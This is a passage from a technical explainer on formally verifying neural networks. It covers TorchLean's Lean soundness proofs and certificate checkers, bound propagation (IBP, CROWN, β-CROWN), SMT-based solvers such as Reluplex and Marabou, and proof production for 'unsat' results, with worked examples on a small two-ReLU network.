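For any input in the square, line 0 is correct by assumption. Line 1 is then correct by the linear lemma, line 2 by the ReLU lemma, and line 3 by the linear lemma again. The same argument works for a graph of any length because each operation uses only earlier lines.

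George and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem E.1, which applies to any table of values and any table of intervals for the same graph. If the input lies in its interval, each value follows from the values it depends on, and each interval follows by the IBP rule from the intervals of those values, then every value lies in its interval. The theorem holds however the interval table was produced, so it also covers tables produced outside Lean.

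Theorem E.2 applies this to two Lean functions, one that evaluates the graph and another, `runIBP?`, that computes the intervals. By convention, the question mark means that the function can fail, which happens here if a parameter is missing or two dimensions disagree. Both theorems cover only nodes that have both a value and an interval, so a failed run proves nothing. They also cover only a supported set of operations. Anyone who adds an operation has to prove its lemma but does not have to change the induction.

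### Linear bounds

The same plan works for CROWN, with straight lines in place of intervals. The hardest ReLU lemma is the one for the upper line of the triangle, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying both sides by u − l avoids the division:

```lean
theorem relu_upper {l u z : ℝ} (hl : l ≤ 0) (hu : 0 ≤ u)
    (h1 : l ≤ z) (h2 : z ≤ u) :
    (u - l) * max z 0 ≤ u * (z - l) := by
  have p := mul_nonneg (neg_nonneg.mpr hl) (sub_nonneg.mpr h2)
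  have q := mul_nonneg hu (sub_nonneg.mpr h1)
  rcases max_cases z 0 with ⟨a, _⟩ | ⟨a, _⟩ <;> rw [a] <;> nlinarith
```

The fact `p` is −l·(u − z) ≥ 0, and `q` is u·(z − l) ≥ 0. When z is positive, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by −l·(u − z), which is nonnegative by `p`. When z is negative, the left side is 0 and the inequality follows from `q`.

TorchLean separates the induction from these lemmas. According to LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, TorchLean's own reference documentation, the theorem about CROWN certificates takes the rule for computing one node's bounds as a parameter. Plain CROWN, α,β-CROWN and certificates with case splits can then share one theorem if someone proves each format's rule sound. For transcendental operations such as exp and tanh, the rule's soundness is an explicit assumption that the user's workflow has to supply.

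An assumption of this kind is easy to miss because it is a hypothesis of the theorem, and `#print axioms` lists only axioms. Someone who uses the theorem on a tanh network must either prove the hypothesis or add it to their own theorem, where a reader will find it only by reading the full statement.

When TorchLean has no linear relaxation for an operation, it uses the interval bounds instead, treating them as lines with slope zero. These bounds are still sound, but they discard the dependence between values that makes CROWN better than IBP.

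### Letting another program do the search

α-CROWN may take many gradient steps to find good slopes, but one pass through the network is enough to confirm the bounds they give. Lean therefore doesn't need to repeat the search, or even contain the code for it. George and colleagues let an outside optimizer write its result to a JSON file, the certificate, and have a Lean program recompute the bounds. They describe the intended theorem about the checker as

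checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧)

where G is the graph, Φ the property and C the certificate. The optimizer doesn't appear in the theorem. If it has a bug, it may produce a certificate that fails, or one that happens to be correct anyway.

For each node, an α,β-CROWN certificate contains an interval, a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input, and, at a ReLU, the slopes α and an optional record of which units are always on or always off. With both slopes set to 0, the certificate for the small network amounts to this:

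| Value | Interval | Lower function | Upper function |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [−2, 2] | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 |
| z2 | [−2, 2] | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| h1 | [0, 2] | 0 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 |
| h2 | [0, 2] | 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 |
| y | [0, 4] | 0 | x1 + 2 |

The checker first tests that every node in the file exists in the graph, that the shapes match, and that each node's parents come before it. It then recomputes each row from the rows above and compares the result with the file. Finally, it tests whether the bounds on the output imply the property. Here x1 + 2 is at most 3 on the square, so the certificate proves y ≤ 3 but not y ≤ 2.5.

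The last step for a classifier is to check that the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. For a controller, the last step may be to check that a function measuring distance from the target state decreases everywhere in a region.

George and colleagues describe the comparison with the certificate file in two ways. In one, the certificate's bound may be looser than the recomputed one but not tighter. In the other, the two bounds must match after the checker rounds both to a fixed grid. The first rule is sound because a looser interval contains the recomputed one, which contains the true value. The second can accept a bound that is slightly tighter than the recomputed one. On a grid with a step of 0.001, a certificate bound of 2.4998 matches a recomputed bound of 2.5003, but only the first is below 2.5. To be safe, the checker has to use the recomputed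 bound in the final test.

A checker of this kind also rejects some true bounds. The previous section derived y ≤ x1 + 1 from a constraint linking the two ReLUs, which would prove y ≤ 2.5. If the last row of the table contained x1 + 1, the checker would recompute x1 + 2 and reject the certificate, because its rule relaxes each ReLU separately. George and colleagues leave certificates with cutting planes to future work.

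### Fixed ReLU phases and several input regions

The record of on and off units holds a number β for each ReLU, which is 1 if the unit is always on, −1 if it is always off, and 0 if it is unstable. A unit with β = 1 gets the exact formula h = z, and one with β = −1 gets h = 0. The checker accepts β = 1 only if the lower limit of the pre-activation is at least 0, and β = −1 only if the upper limit is at most 0.

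On the full square, both units of the small network are unstable, so β can't help. But the certificate can divide the square into smaller boxes, called *leaves*, and give separate bounds for each. Cutting the square into quarters is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5:

| x1 | x2 | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Upper bound on y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | on | unstable | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
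| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | unstable | on | 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | unstable | off | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 1 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | off | unstable | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.5 | 1 |

In each quarter, one ReLU is stable and needs no approximation, and the other has a smaller triangle than before.

A certificate with several leaves must prove that the property holds on each leaf and that the leaves together cover the whole region. If someone deleted the first two rows, the remaining two would still be correct and would appear to prove y ≤ 1, which is false. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

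George and colleagues list coverage among the properties the checker validates. For the files that α,β-CROWN exports, the manual describes a narrower check. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* says that the solver does the splitting outside Lean, and that Lean checks a "structural predicate" for each leaf, which includes whether its box lies inside the original one. All the rows left after the deletion above would pass that test. Before relying on such a certificate, a user should find out whether their version also checks coverage and recomputes the bounds on every leaf. Storing the cuts as a tree, in which each cut divides one box into two along a single coordinate, makes coverage easy to check.

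The test on β also limits which splits a certificate can use. A solver might split on a ReLU instead of an input and consider the case z1 ≥ 0. This case covers the half of the square on one side of a diagonal, and the smallest box containing that half is the whole square. The recomputed interval for z1 is therefore still [−2, 2], so the checker would reject β = 1. To check such a split, the checker needs a rule that uses z1 ≥ 0 as an extra constraint.

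### From an accepted certificate to a theorem

When the checker accepts a certificate, what exists is a program's output. TorchLean's README lists what else a theorem needs: a soundness theorem for the checker, its hypotheses, and evidence of acceptance that the kernel has checked. A very small checker has room for all three. The one below computes the IBP upper bound for the two-ReLU network on a box whose corners are whole numbers, and compares it with c:

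```lean
def check (u1 l2 u2 c : ℤ) : Bool :=
  decide (max (u1 + u2) 0 + max (u1 - l2) 0 ≤ c)

theorem check_sound (u1 l2 u2 c : ℤ) (x1 x2 : ℝ)
    (h : check u1 l2 u2 c = true)
    (h1 : x1 ≤ u1) (h2 : l2 ≤ x2) (h3 : x2 ≤ u2) :
    net x1 x2 ≤ c := by
  have hz : max (u1 + u2) 0 + max (u1 - l2) 0 ≤ c :=
    of_decide_eq_true h
  have hc : max ((u1 : ℝ) + u2) 0 + max ((u1 : ℝ) - l2) 0 ≤ c := by
    exact_mod_cast hz
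  have a := max_le_max (add_le_add h1 h3) (le_refl (0 : ℝ))
  have b := max_le_max (sub_le_sub h1 h2) (le_refl (0 : ℝ))
  unfold net
  linarith

theorem accepted : check 1 (-1) 1 4 = true := by decide
```

The function `net` is defined in the section on translation, and the arguments `u1`, `l2` and `u2` are the input limits that matter for an upper bound. The theorem `check_sound` holds for every box and every c. Its hypotheses `h1` to `h3` require the input to lie within the limits. The last line proves that `check` accepts the bound y ≤ 4 on the square, which the kernel confirms by evaluating `check` itself. Combining this result with `check_sound` gives a kernel proof that the bound holds.

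Running `check 1 (-1) 1 4` executes the check but does not produce a kernel-checked proof of the result. Even if the kernel checked that the result was "true", without `check_sound` this would be a fact about integers, with no proved connection to the network.

If `check` used native floats instead of integers, `native_decide` could still supply the last line, but proving `check_sound` would require extra assumptions. A theorem about the network would then depend on those assumptions as well as on trusting the compiler.

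LeanDojo's *Verification* uses "proved" when Lean has a theorem, "checked" when Lean has recomputed or validated an outside file, and "assumed" for a step taken on trust. The manual also recommends that "verified" "always come with a noun", as in "verified shape check".

LeanCert, a separate Lean package, is organised around the same distinction. Given a goal in Lean, an untrusted search looks for a certificate for an interval bound, a root or an integral, and an executable checker tests it. LeanCert then proves that the checker returns "true", and a soundness theorem turns this into a proof of the original goal. Users can also work from Python and export a result as a Lean project with fixed versions, so that others can rebuild the proof with the kernel. LeanCert's design therefore includes the steps that an executable check leaves out, but for general mathematical expressions rather than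 TorchLean's graphs. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which Murray attacked, is another bound checker with a formal soundness proof.

### Results on MNIST

George and colleagues tested their bounds on 30 queries about fully connected MNIST classifiers, in the format of the VNN-COMP competition. A query counts as safe if the bounds rule out every counterexample.

| Program | Method | Safe, out of 30 | Time |
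|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN, working backwards from the property | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | The same, with α slopes from an outside optimizer | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside producer on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside producer on an A100 GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

If the outside producer is right, at least 13 of the 30 properties are true, and Lean confirmed fewer than half of them. The table doesn't show how many of the other 17 are true.

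Importing the slopes made the Lean run faster but didn't settle any more queries. George and colleagues conclude that tighter results probably require adding more to the certificate, such as case splits or better bounds on the hidden layers. This fits the previous section's example of a later unit, ReLU(y − 2.5). The triangle's upper line reaches 1.5 with the IBP limits and 0.5 with CROWN's, and no choice of α changes that line once the limits are fixed.

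The paper describes the three Lean rows as "Lean-verified", but by the definitions above they are executable checks. The program used native 64-bit floats, so Theorem E.2 applies to its output only under an assumption about how those floats behave. The six results are still very likely correct, because 64-bit rounding errors are tiny and would matter only if a bound cleared the threshold by a very small margin. Turning the results into kernel proofs would require redoing the computation in arithmetic that Lean can reason about, such as fractions or TorchLean's bit-level intervals, and proving acceptance within the kernel. This would take far longer than 22 seconds.

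The seven additional results from the outside producer have weaker support. George and colleagues count these as TorchLean results only once the Lean checker has replayed the exported files, and the table shows no such replay.

Every row also depends on the Python script that converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, which has not been proved correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even ONNX's description of addition relies on outside sources such as NumPy for the broadcasting rules. A kernel proof about the converted network would not show that the conversion was correct.

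### Results on handwritten digits

The second test used a classifier for 8 by 8 images of digits, with 64 inputs and 10 scores. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, the Lean checker confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 in each input could alter the predicted digit. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and at most 0.057.

These figures show that checking a file of bounds can take very little computation. They don't show that the method works for neural networks in general, because the classifier is linear. It has no ReLUs, so it needs no triangles, slopes or phases, and IBP computes the exact range of each score.

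At least 31 correctly classified images went without a certificate. Some of these may be robust, because the test compares separate ranges for the scores. Subtracting the scores before computing any range, as Gowal and colleagues do, avoids this loss, and for a linear classifier it gives an exact answer. A changed image keeps its label against a given rival whenever

current gap between the scores > ε · Σ|w_j − v_j|

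where w and v are the weights of the two classes. Comparing separate ranges replaces |w_j − v_j| with |w_j| + |v_j|, which is never smaller and is often much larger.

According to TorchLean's README, users of the current version can request such a check on a model just trained in Lean by calling `trained.verify` with a central input and a radius.

### Bounds for physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network is trained to solve a differential equation. One of the examples that George and colleagues use is the viscous Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

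u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0

Here u is the speed of the fluid at position x and time t, the subscripts denote derivatives, and ν is the viscosity. The network takes x and t and outputs u. Its *residual* is the left side of the equation, which would be 0 everywhere for an exact solution. Training makes the residual small at sampled points, while verification is meant to prove that it stays below some tolerance throughout a region.

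This requires bounds on the network's derivatives as well as its output. TorchLean computes them by carrying extra intervals through the graph. A linear layer treats derivatives like values, except that the constants drop out. If z has first and second derivatives z′ and z″ with respect to x, and h = tanh(z), then

h′ = (1 − h²)·z′

h″ = (1 − h²)·z″ − 2h·(1 − h²)·(z′)²

Replacing each quantity on the right-hand side with its interval gives intervals for h′ and h″. George and colleagues use these forward passes instead of differentiating the backpropagation graph a second time, because that graph can contain non-smooth operations. The passes cover the smooth operations in their examples, such as tanh and linear layers, and require low-dimensional inputs.

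Ordinary interval arithmetic then combines the results. Suppose that ν = 0.1 and that, on some small box of positions and times,

- u lies in [0.4, 0.5] and u_x in [0.2, 0.22], so u·u_x lies in [0.08, 0.11];
- u_t lies in [−0.11, −0.09];
- u_xx lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so ν·u_xx lies in [−0.01, 0.01].

The residual then lies between −0.11 + 0.08 − 0.01 = −0.04 and −0.09 + 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.03, so its size is at most 0.04 everywhere in the box. Dividing a large region into small boxes usually gives much tighter bounds than using a single box, for the same reason that quartering the square helped above.

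Theorem E.4 in the paper assumes sound bounds on every term over a region and derives the bound on the residual over that region. Theorems E.1 and E.2 don't prove that the derivative bounds are sound, because they concern only the values in the graph, so the derivative passes need their own soundness lemmas. The paper's main text also describes checking the residual "at verification points". Bounds at isolated points would not cover the gaps between them, so a claim about the whole region needs boxes that cover it.

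George and colleagues describe this method without reporting a residual bound for a trained network, so it isn't yet clear how tight the bounds are in practice. Even a small residual wouldn't show that the network solves the intended problem. For example, the function u = 0 satisfies the Burgers equation exactly but is wrong if the fluid was moving at the start. A full proof of accuracy would also have to bound the errors in the initial and boundary values, and show that a small residual can't lead to a large error in u.

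TorchLean treats other scientific computations in a similar way. LeanDojo's *Scientific ML Verification* describes an example in which an outside program produces a piecewise polynomial and writes it in a small certificate format, which Lean parses and checks. Polynomials with rational coefficients suit this approach because Lean can evaluate them exactly, whereas bounds on tanh depend on an approximation that also needs justification.

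## Solving verification queries exactly with SMT and case splitting

Bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. For the two-ReLU network, the triangle relaxation proves y ≤ 3 but not y ≤ 2.5, which also holds. An exact solver decides such a query by splitting it into cases where each ReLU is fixed as on or off and is therefore linear.

### Either-or constraints

A linear layer is already a list of equations. A ReLU with input z and output h is a choice between two sets of linear constraints, so the search for a counterexample in the small network becomes

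```
z1 = x1 + x2       z2 = x1 − x2       y = h1 + h2
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1        −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1        y ≥ 2.5
(z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)  or  (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
(z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)  or  (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
```

In an SMT solver, one program picks a side of each "or", and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the first program picks a different combination. A stable ReLU offers no real choice, but n unstable ones allow up to 2^n combinations. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason why the plain encoding doesn't scale to large networks.

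The blow-up also happens in practice. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases.

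### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, and that one can translate any other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly into a question about a ReLU network. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

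If someone supplies the on or off state of every ReLU in a counterexample, only linear constraints remain, which a program can solve quickly.

For the second part, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete. A convenient one is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

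1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false.

If every input is 1/2, the bracket adds up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied, even though 1/2 is not a truth value. To detect fractional inputs, the network also computes ReLU(2t − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2t) for each input t. This equals |2t − 1|, which reaches 1 only when t is 0 or 1.

The output is the sum of all these terms. With n variables and m clauses, it is at most n + m, and it equals this bound exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Deciding whether the output can reach n + m therefore solves 3-SAT. The network needs only one hidden layer, with 2n + m ReLUs.

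Unless every NP problem can be solved quickly, every exact solver must be slow on some networks. The result doesn't identify those networks, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### Simplex and Reluplex

Simplex, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, searches for values that satisfy a list of equations while keeping every variable within its limits. The equations express some variables, called *basic*, in terms of the others. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable and recompute the basic ones, so the equations always hold. If a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex *pivots* by rearranging that variable's equation to swap it with a non-basic variable that can change in the direction needed without leaving its own limits. It then moves the first variable back within its limits. If the equation has no suitable non-basic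 variable, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, extends this to ReLUs. It treats z and h as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(z, 0). It repeatedly corrects a variable that is outside its bounds or, if there is none, a ReLU that violates this equation.

Here is one possible run on the small network with the false property y < 1.9, so the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 1.9:

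| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y | Next problem to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | h1 should be 0, or z1 should be 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | x1 is above 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | h2 should be 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | h1 should be 1.9 |
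| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 | none |

Every row satisfies the three linear equations. In step 4, raising h2 lowers h1 because y is held at 1.9. Step 5 pivots so that y can change instead. The solver then finds the counterexample (1, 0.9) without having split on either ReLU.

If repeated corrections fail to fix a ReLU, Reluplex splits the search into two branches, one assuming z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0, and continues in each. This policy is called *splitting on demand*. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five corrections.

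*Bound tightening* can make a split unnecessary. Each equation limits its variables, and a new limit on one variable may tighten the limits on others. For the true property, where the solver assumes y ≥ 2.5, this is enough to finish the proof:

1. Both pre-activations are at most 2, so h1 and h2 are at most 2.
2. Since h1 = y − h2, h1 is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. By the same argument, h2 is at least 0.5.
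3. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so h1 = z1 and h2 = z2.
4. Then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

The argument works backwards from the assumed output, unlike interval bound propagation and CROWN as described earlier. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tightening to settle the rest.

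When a branch ends in a contradiction, the solver can also identify which splits caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction depends only on the first five, it can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together, because their other branches would fail for the same reason. Modern SAT and SMT solvers also record the combination of branch choices responsible as a new constraint, called a *learned clause*, which rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

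With these techniques, Reluplex solved all eight queries that Katz and colleagues had given to the general-purpose solvers, each in at most 93 seconds. All eight had counterexamples, but proving that a query has none can take much longer. Reluplex proved for all 42 networks tested that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This took an average of about 11 minutes and about 1,240 splits per network, compared with a worst case of 2^300 combinations for 300 ReLUs. For another property, about a distant and much slower intruder, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks and timed out on four more.

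Reluplex was this fast partly because it used floating-point arithmetic. SMT solvers normally compute with exact fractions, but a large network can need millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee soundness.

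### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default search. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which all the ReLUs are violated and tries to reduce the total to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. If DeepSoI fails, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

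Marabou also represents splits more efficiently. For every ReLU, it introduces a variable a = h − z, which is never negative. Setting the upper limit of a to 0 turns the ReLU on, because then h = z, and setting the upper limit of h to 0 turns it off. Each split therefore changes a limit instead of adding an equation, which cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

By default, Marabou also runs a CROWN analysis in every new branch and passes the tighter bounds to simplex. Modern SMT-style verifiers therefore rely on the same linear bounds as the tools in the next group.

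### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

In *branch and bound*, the verifier first computes an upper bound on y over the whole region. If the bound is below the threshold, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the query into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each one. It keeps splitting until every case has a bound below the threshold or it finds a counterexample.

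CROWN alone isn't quite sufficient for the bounding step. After a ReLU has been split, CROWN can replace it with the right straight line, but it can't use the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 to restrict the inputs. Suppose the small network had a third unit with z3 = x1 − 0.5, and take the case where the first two units are off. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, both can be off only if x1 ≤ 0, so z3 is at most −0.5 and the third unit must also be off. CROWN maximises z3 over the whole square and gets z3 ≤ 0.5, so it still treats the third unit as unstable.

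The solution in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is to give every split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0. (In TorchLean's certificates, by contrast, β records whether a unit is on or off.) When z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the quantities −z1 and −z2 are non-negative, so adding any positive multiple of them to an upper bound leaves it valid. With β = 1/2 for both,

z3 ≤ (x1 − 0.5) − z1/2 − z2/2 = −0.5.

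The program uses gradient steps to search for good values of β and the slopes α together. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose it assumes that the first two units are off and the third is on. Then −z1, −z2 and z3 would all be non-negative, and so would −z1/2 − z2/2 + z3. But that expression always equals −0.5. Adding t times the expression to any upper bound lowers the bound by t/2, so the verifier can push it below any threshold by increasing t. CROWN without β might fail to rule out such an empty case even when no ReLUs are left to split, and earlier tools had to call a linear-programming solver to do so. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete over the real numbers.

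They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. This table shows the smallest of the three networks:

| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, same rule for choosing splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better rule for choosing splits | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

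The older method's developers reported the results in the first row, so the hardware differed as well as the algorithm. β-CROWN explored hundreds of times as many branches, but it was faster because each one took around half a millisecond, compared with more than two seconds for the linear-programming solver. A GPU can bound many branches at once.

The better rule in the last row takes a few promising ReLUs, computes a quick bound for each possible split, and chooses the split that improves the bound most. This roughly halved the time.

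*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to skip branches. Bounds usually improve with every split along a path, so a verifier can split several ReLUs at once and backtrack if it has split more than necessary. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries, this cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. Bounds don't always improve, because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes after each split and may find worse ones. The bound got worse somewhere along 28% of the paths on one MNIST network, but along less than 3% on each of the other four networks.

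### How the two approaches compare

The match between α-CROWN and the triangle linear program carries over to split queries. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed limits on the hidden units, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints added. With those limits, β-CROWN's advantage on a single case is therefore speed.

Simplex has an advantage when the property is false, because every step produces a concrete assignment that may be a counterexample. A bound doesn't locate a counterexample, so verifiers based on bounds usually run a separate attack to look for one.

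Simplex-based search can also use the assumption y ≥ 2.5 to tighten bounds inside the network, as it did in the four-step argument above. The version of β-CROWN that Wang and colleagues published bounds the hidden units using only the input region and the splits, so it has to branch on the small network, while bound tightening finishes without a split.

### The example as a proof tree

A *proof tree* records the splits and the reason why each final case, or *leaf*, contains no counterexample. With forward bounds alone, the small network needs three leaves:

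```
all inputs: y ≤ 3, undecided
├── z1 ≤ 0: y ≤ 2                     leaf 1
└── z1 ≥ 0: y ≤ 3, undecided
    ├── z2 ≥ 0: y = 2·x1 ≤ 2          leaf 2
    └── z2 ≤ 0: y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2       leaf 3
```

The hand proof at the start had four cases. Here, when the first ReLU is off, we don't need to split on the second, because the second ReLU's triangle relaxation is already tight enough.

The reason at each leaf is a *Farkas certificate*, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The multipliers work as they did in the earlier proof of y ≤ 3, and the certificates for the three leaves are:

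```
Leaf 1:   1  × ( h1 = 0 )
          1  × ( h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 )
         1/2 × ( z2 = x1 − x2 )
         1/2 × ( x1 ≤ 1 )
         1/2 × ( −x2 ≤ 1 )

Leaf 2:   1  × ( h1 = z1 )
          1  × ( h2 = z2 )
          1  × ( z1 = x1 + x2 )
          1  × ( z2 = x1 − x2 )
          2  × ( x1 ≤ 1 )

Leaf 3:   1  × ( h1 = z1 )
          1  × ( h2 = 0 )
          1  × ( z1 = x1 + x2 )
          1  × ( x1 ≤ 1 )
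          1  × ( x2 ≤ 1 )
```

Each list adds up to h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Adding y = h1 + h2 and 2.5 ≤ y, both with multiplier 1, gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false.

Farkas' lemma states that such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear constraints has no solution, so every infeasible leaf has a certificate. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, since it takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison of two numbers.

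### Evidence for "unsat"

Unlike a counterexample, a bare "unsat" gives the user nothing to check.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022) changed Marabou to output a proof tree whenever it returns "unsat". They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did this.

Their certificates are shorter than the lists above because they store multipliers only for the equations. For leaf 2, the equations are

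```
x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
h1 + h2 − y  = 0
z1 − h1      = 0
z2 − h2      = 0
```

and the certificate is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the equations gives 2·x1 − y = 0. The checker then makes the left side as large as the limits allow, with x1 at its upper limit of 1 and y at its lower limit of 2.5. The result is −0.5, so the left side can never be 0 and the leaf has no solution.

Marabou may tighten thousands of limits during a search, and storing a separate proof of each would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower limit and another for its upper limit, and overwrites a list when it tightens that limit. Each new list refers back to the original limits and those added by splits, so the certificate doesn't grow with the number of steps.

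Some steps can't be expressed this way because they use a ReLU as well as the linear equations. Marabou records each of these as a *lemma*, with the name of a rule from a fixed list and a proof of the limit that triggered the rule. Under one rule, h = z if h has a positive lower limit. The four-step argument for the small network would be a tree with a single node and four lemmas, two for h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, and two for h1 = z1 and h2 = z2.

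A program checks a tree by confirming that the root matches the original query, that each split covers both states of a ReLU in the network, that every lemma follows one of the rules, and that every leaf's multipliers give a contradiction.

Isac and colleagues ran 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou returned "unsat" for 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors, which left 16 of the 113 queries without a complete proof. They then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, an exact SMT solver, which confirmed all 77 as "unsat" in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were correct despite the errors in its multipliers. The experiment suggests that it is practical to use a fast verifier for the splitting and a slower, exact solver to repair the few leaves that fail.

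Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. Checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries, on average. The 5.7% somewhat understates the slowdown because the experiments switched off the bound-tightening methods that proof production didn't yet support, and a user who wants proofs loses any speed those methods would have provided. Marabou's preprocessing ran before the proof began, so an error there would go unnoticed unless someone compared the root of the proof tree with the original query.

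Proofs of this kind can also become very large. Isac and colleagues note that if every true property of a ReLU network had a polynomial-size proof, then NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### A checker with proofs of its own

Isac and colleagues' checker is much simpler than Marabou, but it is still a C++ program that uses floating point and has no correctness proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a rewrite of the checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run the programs it reasons about. The new version uses exact arithmetic.

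The central proof in Imandra covers the half of Farkas' lemma needed for soundness, which says that the constraints have no solution if suitable multipliers exist. This half is easy to prove because any solution would also have to satisfy the weighted sum of the constraints, which is a contradiction. The harder half, that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, affects only whether Marabou can find a certificate.

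They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every solution, and that each of Marabou's eight lemma rules is correct. Imandra found the proofs of the lemma rules automatically. They haven't proved the theorem that combines these results, which is that the original query has no solution if the checker accepts a whole tree. They leave this to future work, so "certified" currently applies only to the core of the checker.

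Exact checking was also slow. On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, so a faster version should be possible. At this speed, checking a tree with thousands of leaves for a larger network could take a very long time.

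### Proofs about a smaller network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the proof by replacing the network with an *abstract* network that has fewer neurons and whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the abstract network has no counterexample, neither does the original.

For example, suppose two hidden units always output between 0 and 0.1 and feed into the same unit in the next layer with weights 2 and 3. One can delete the two hidden units and add an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5 to the next unit's input. The abstract network then produces a range of outputs for each input, and this range always contains the original network's output.

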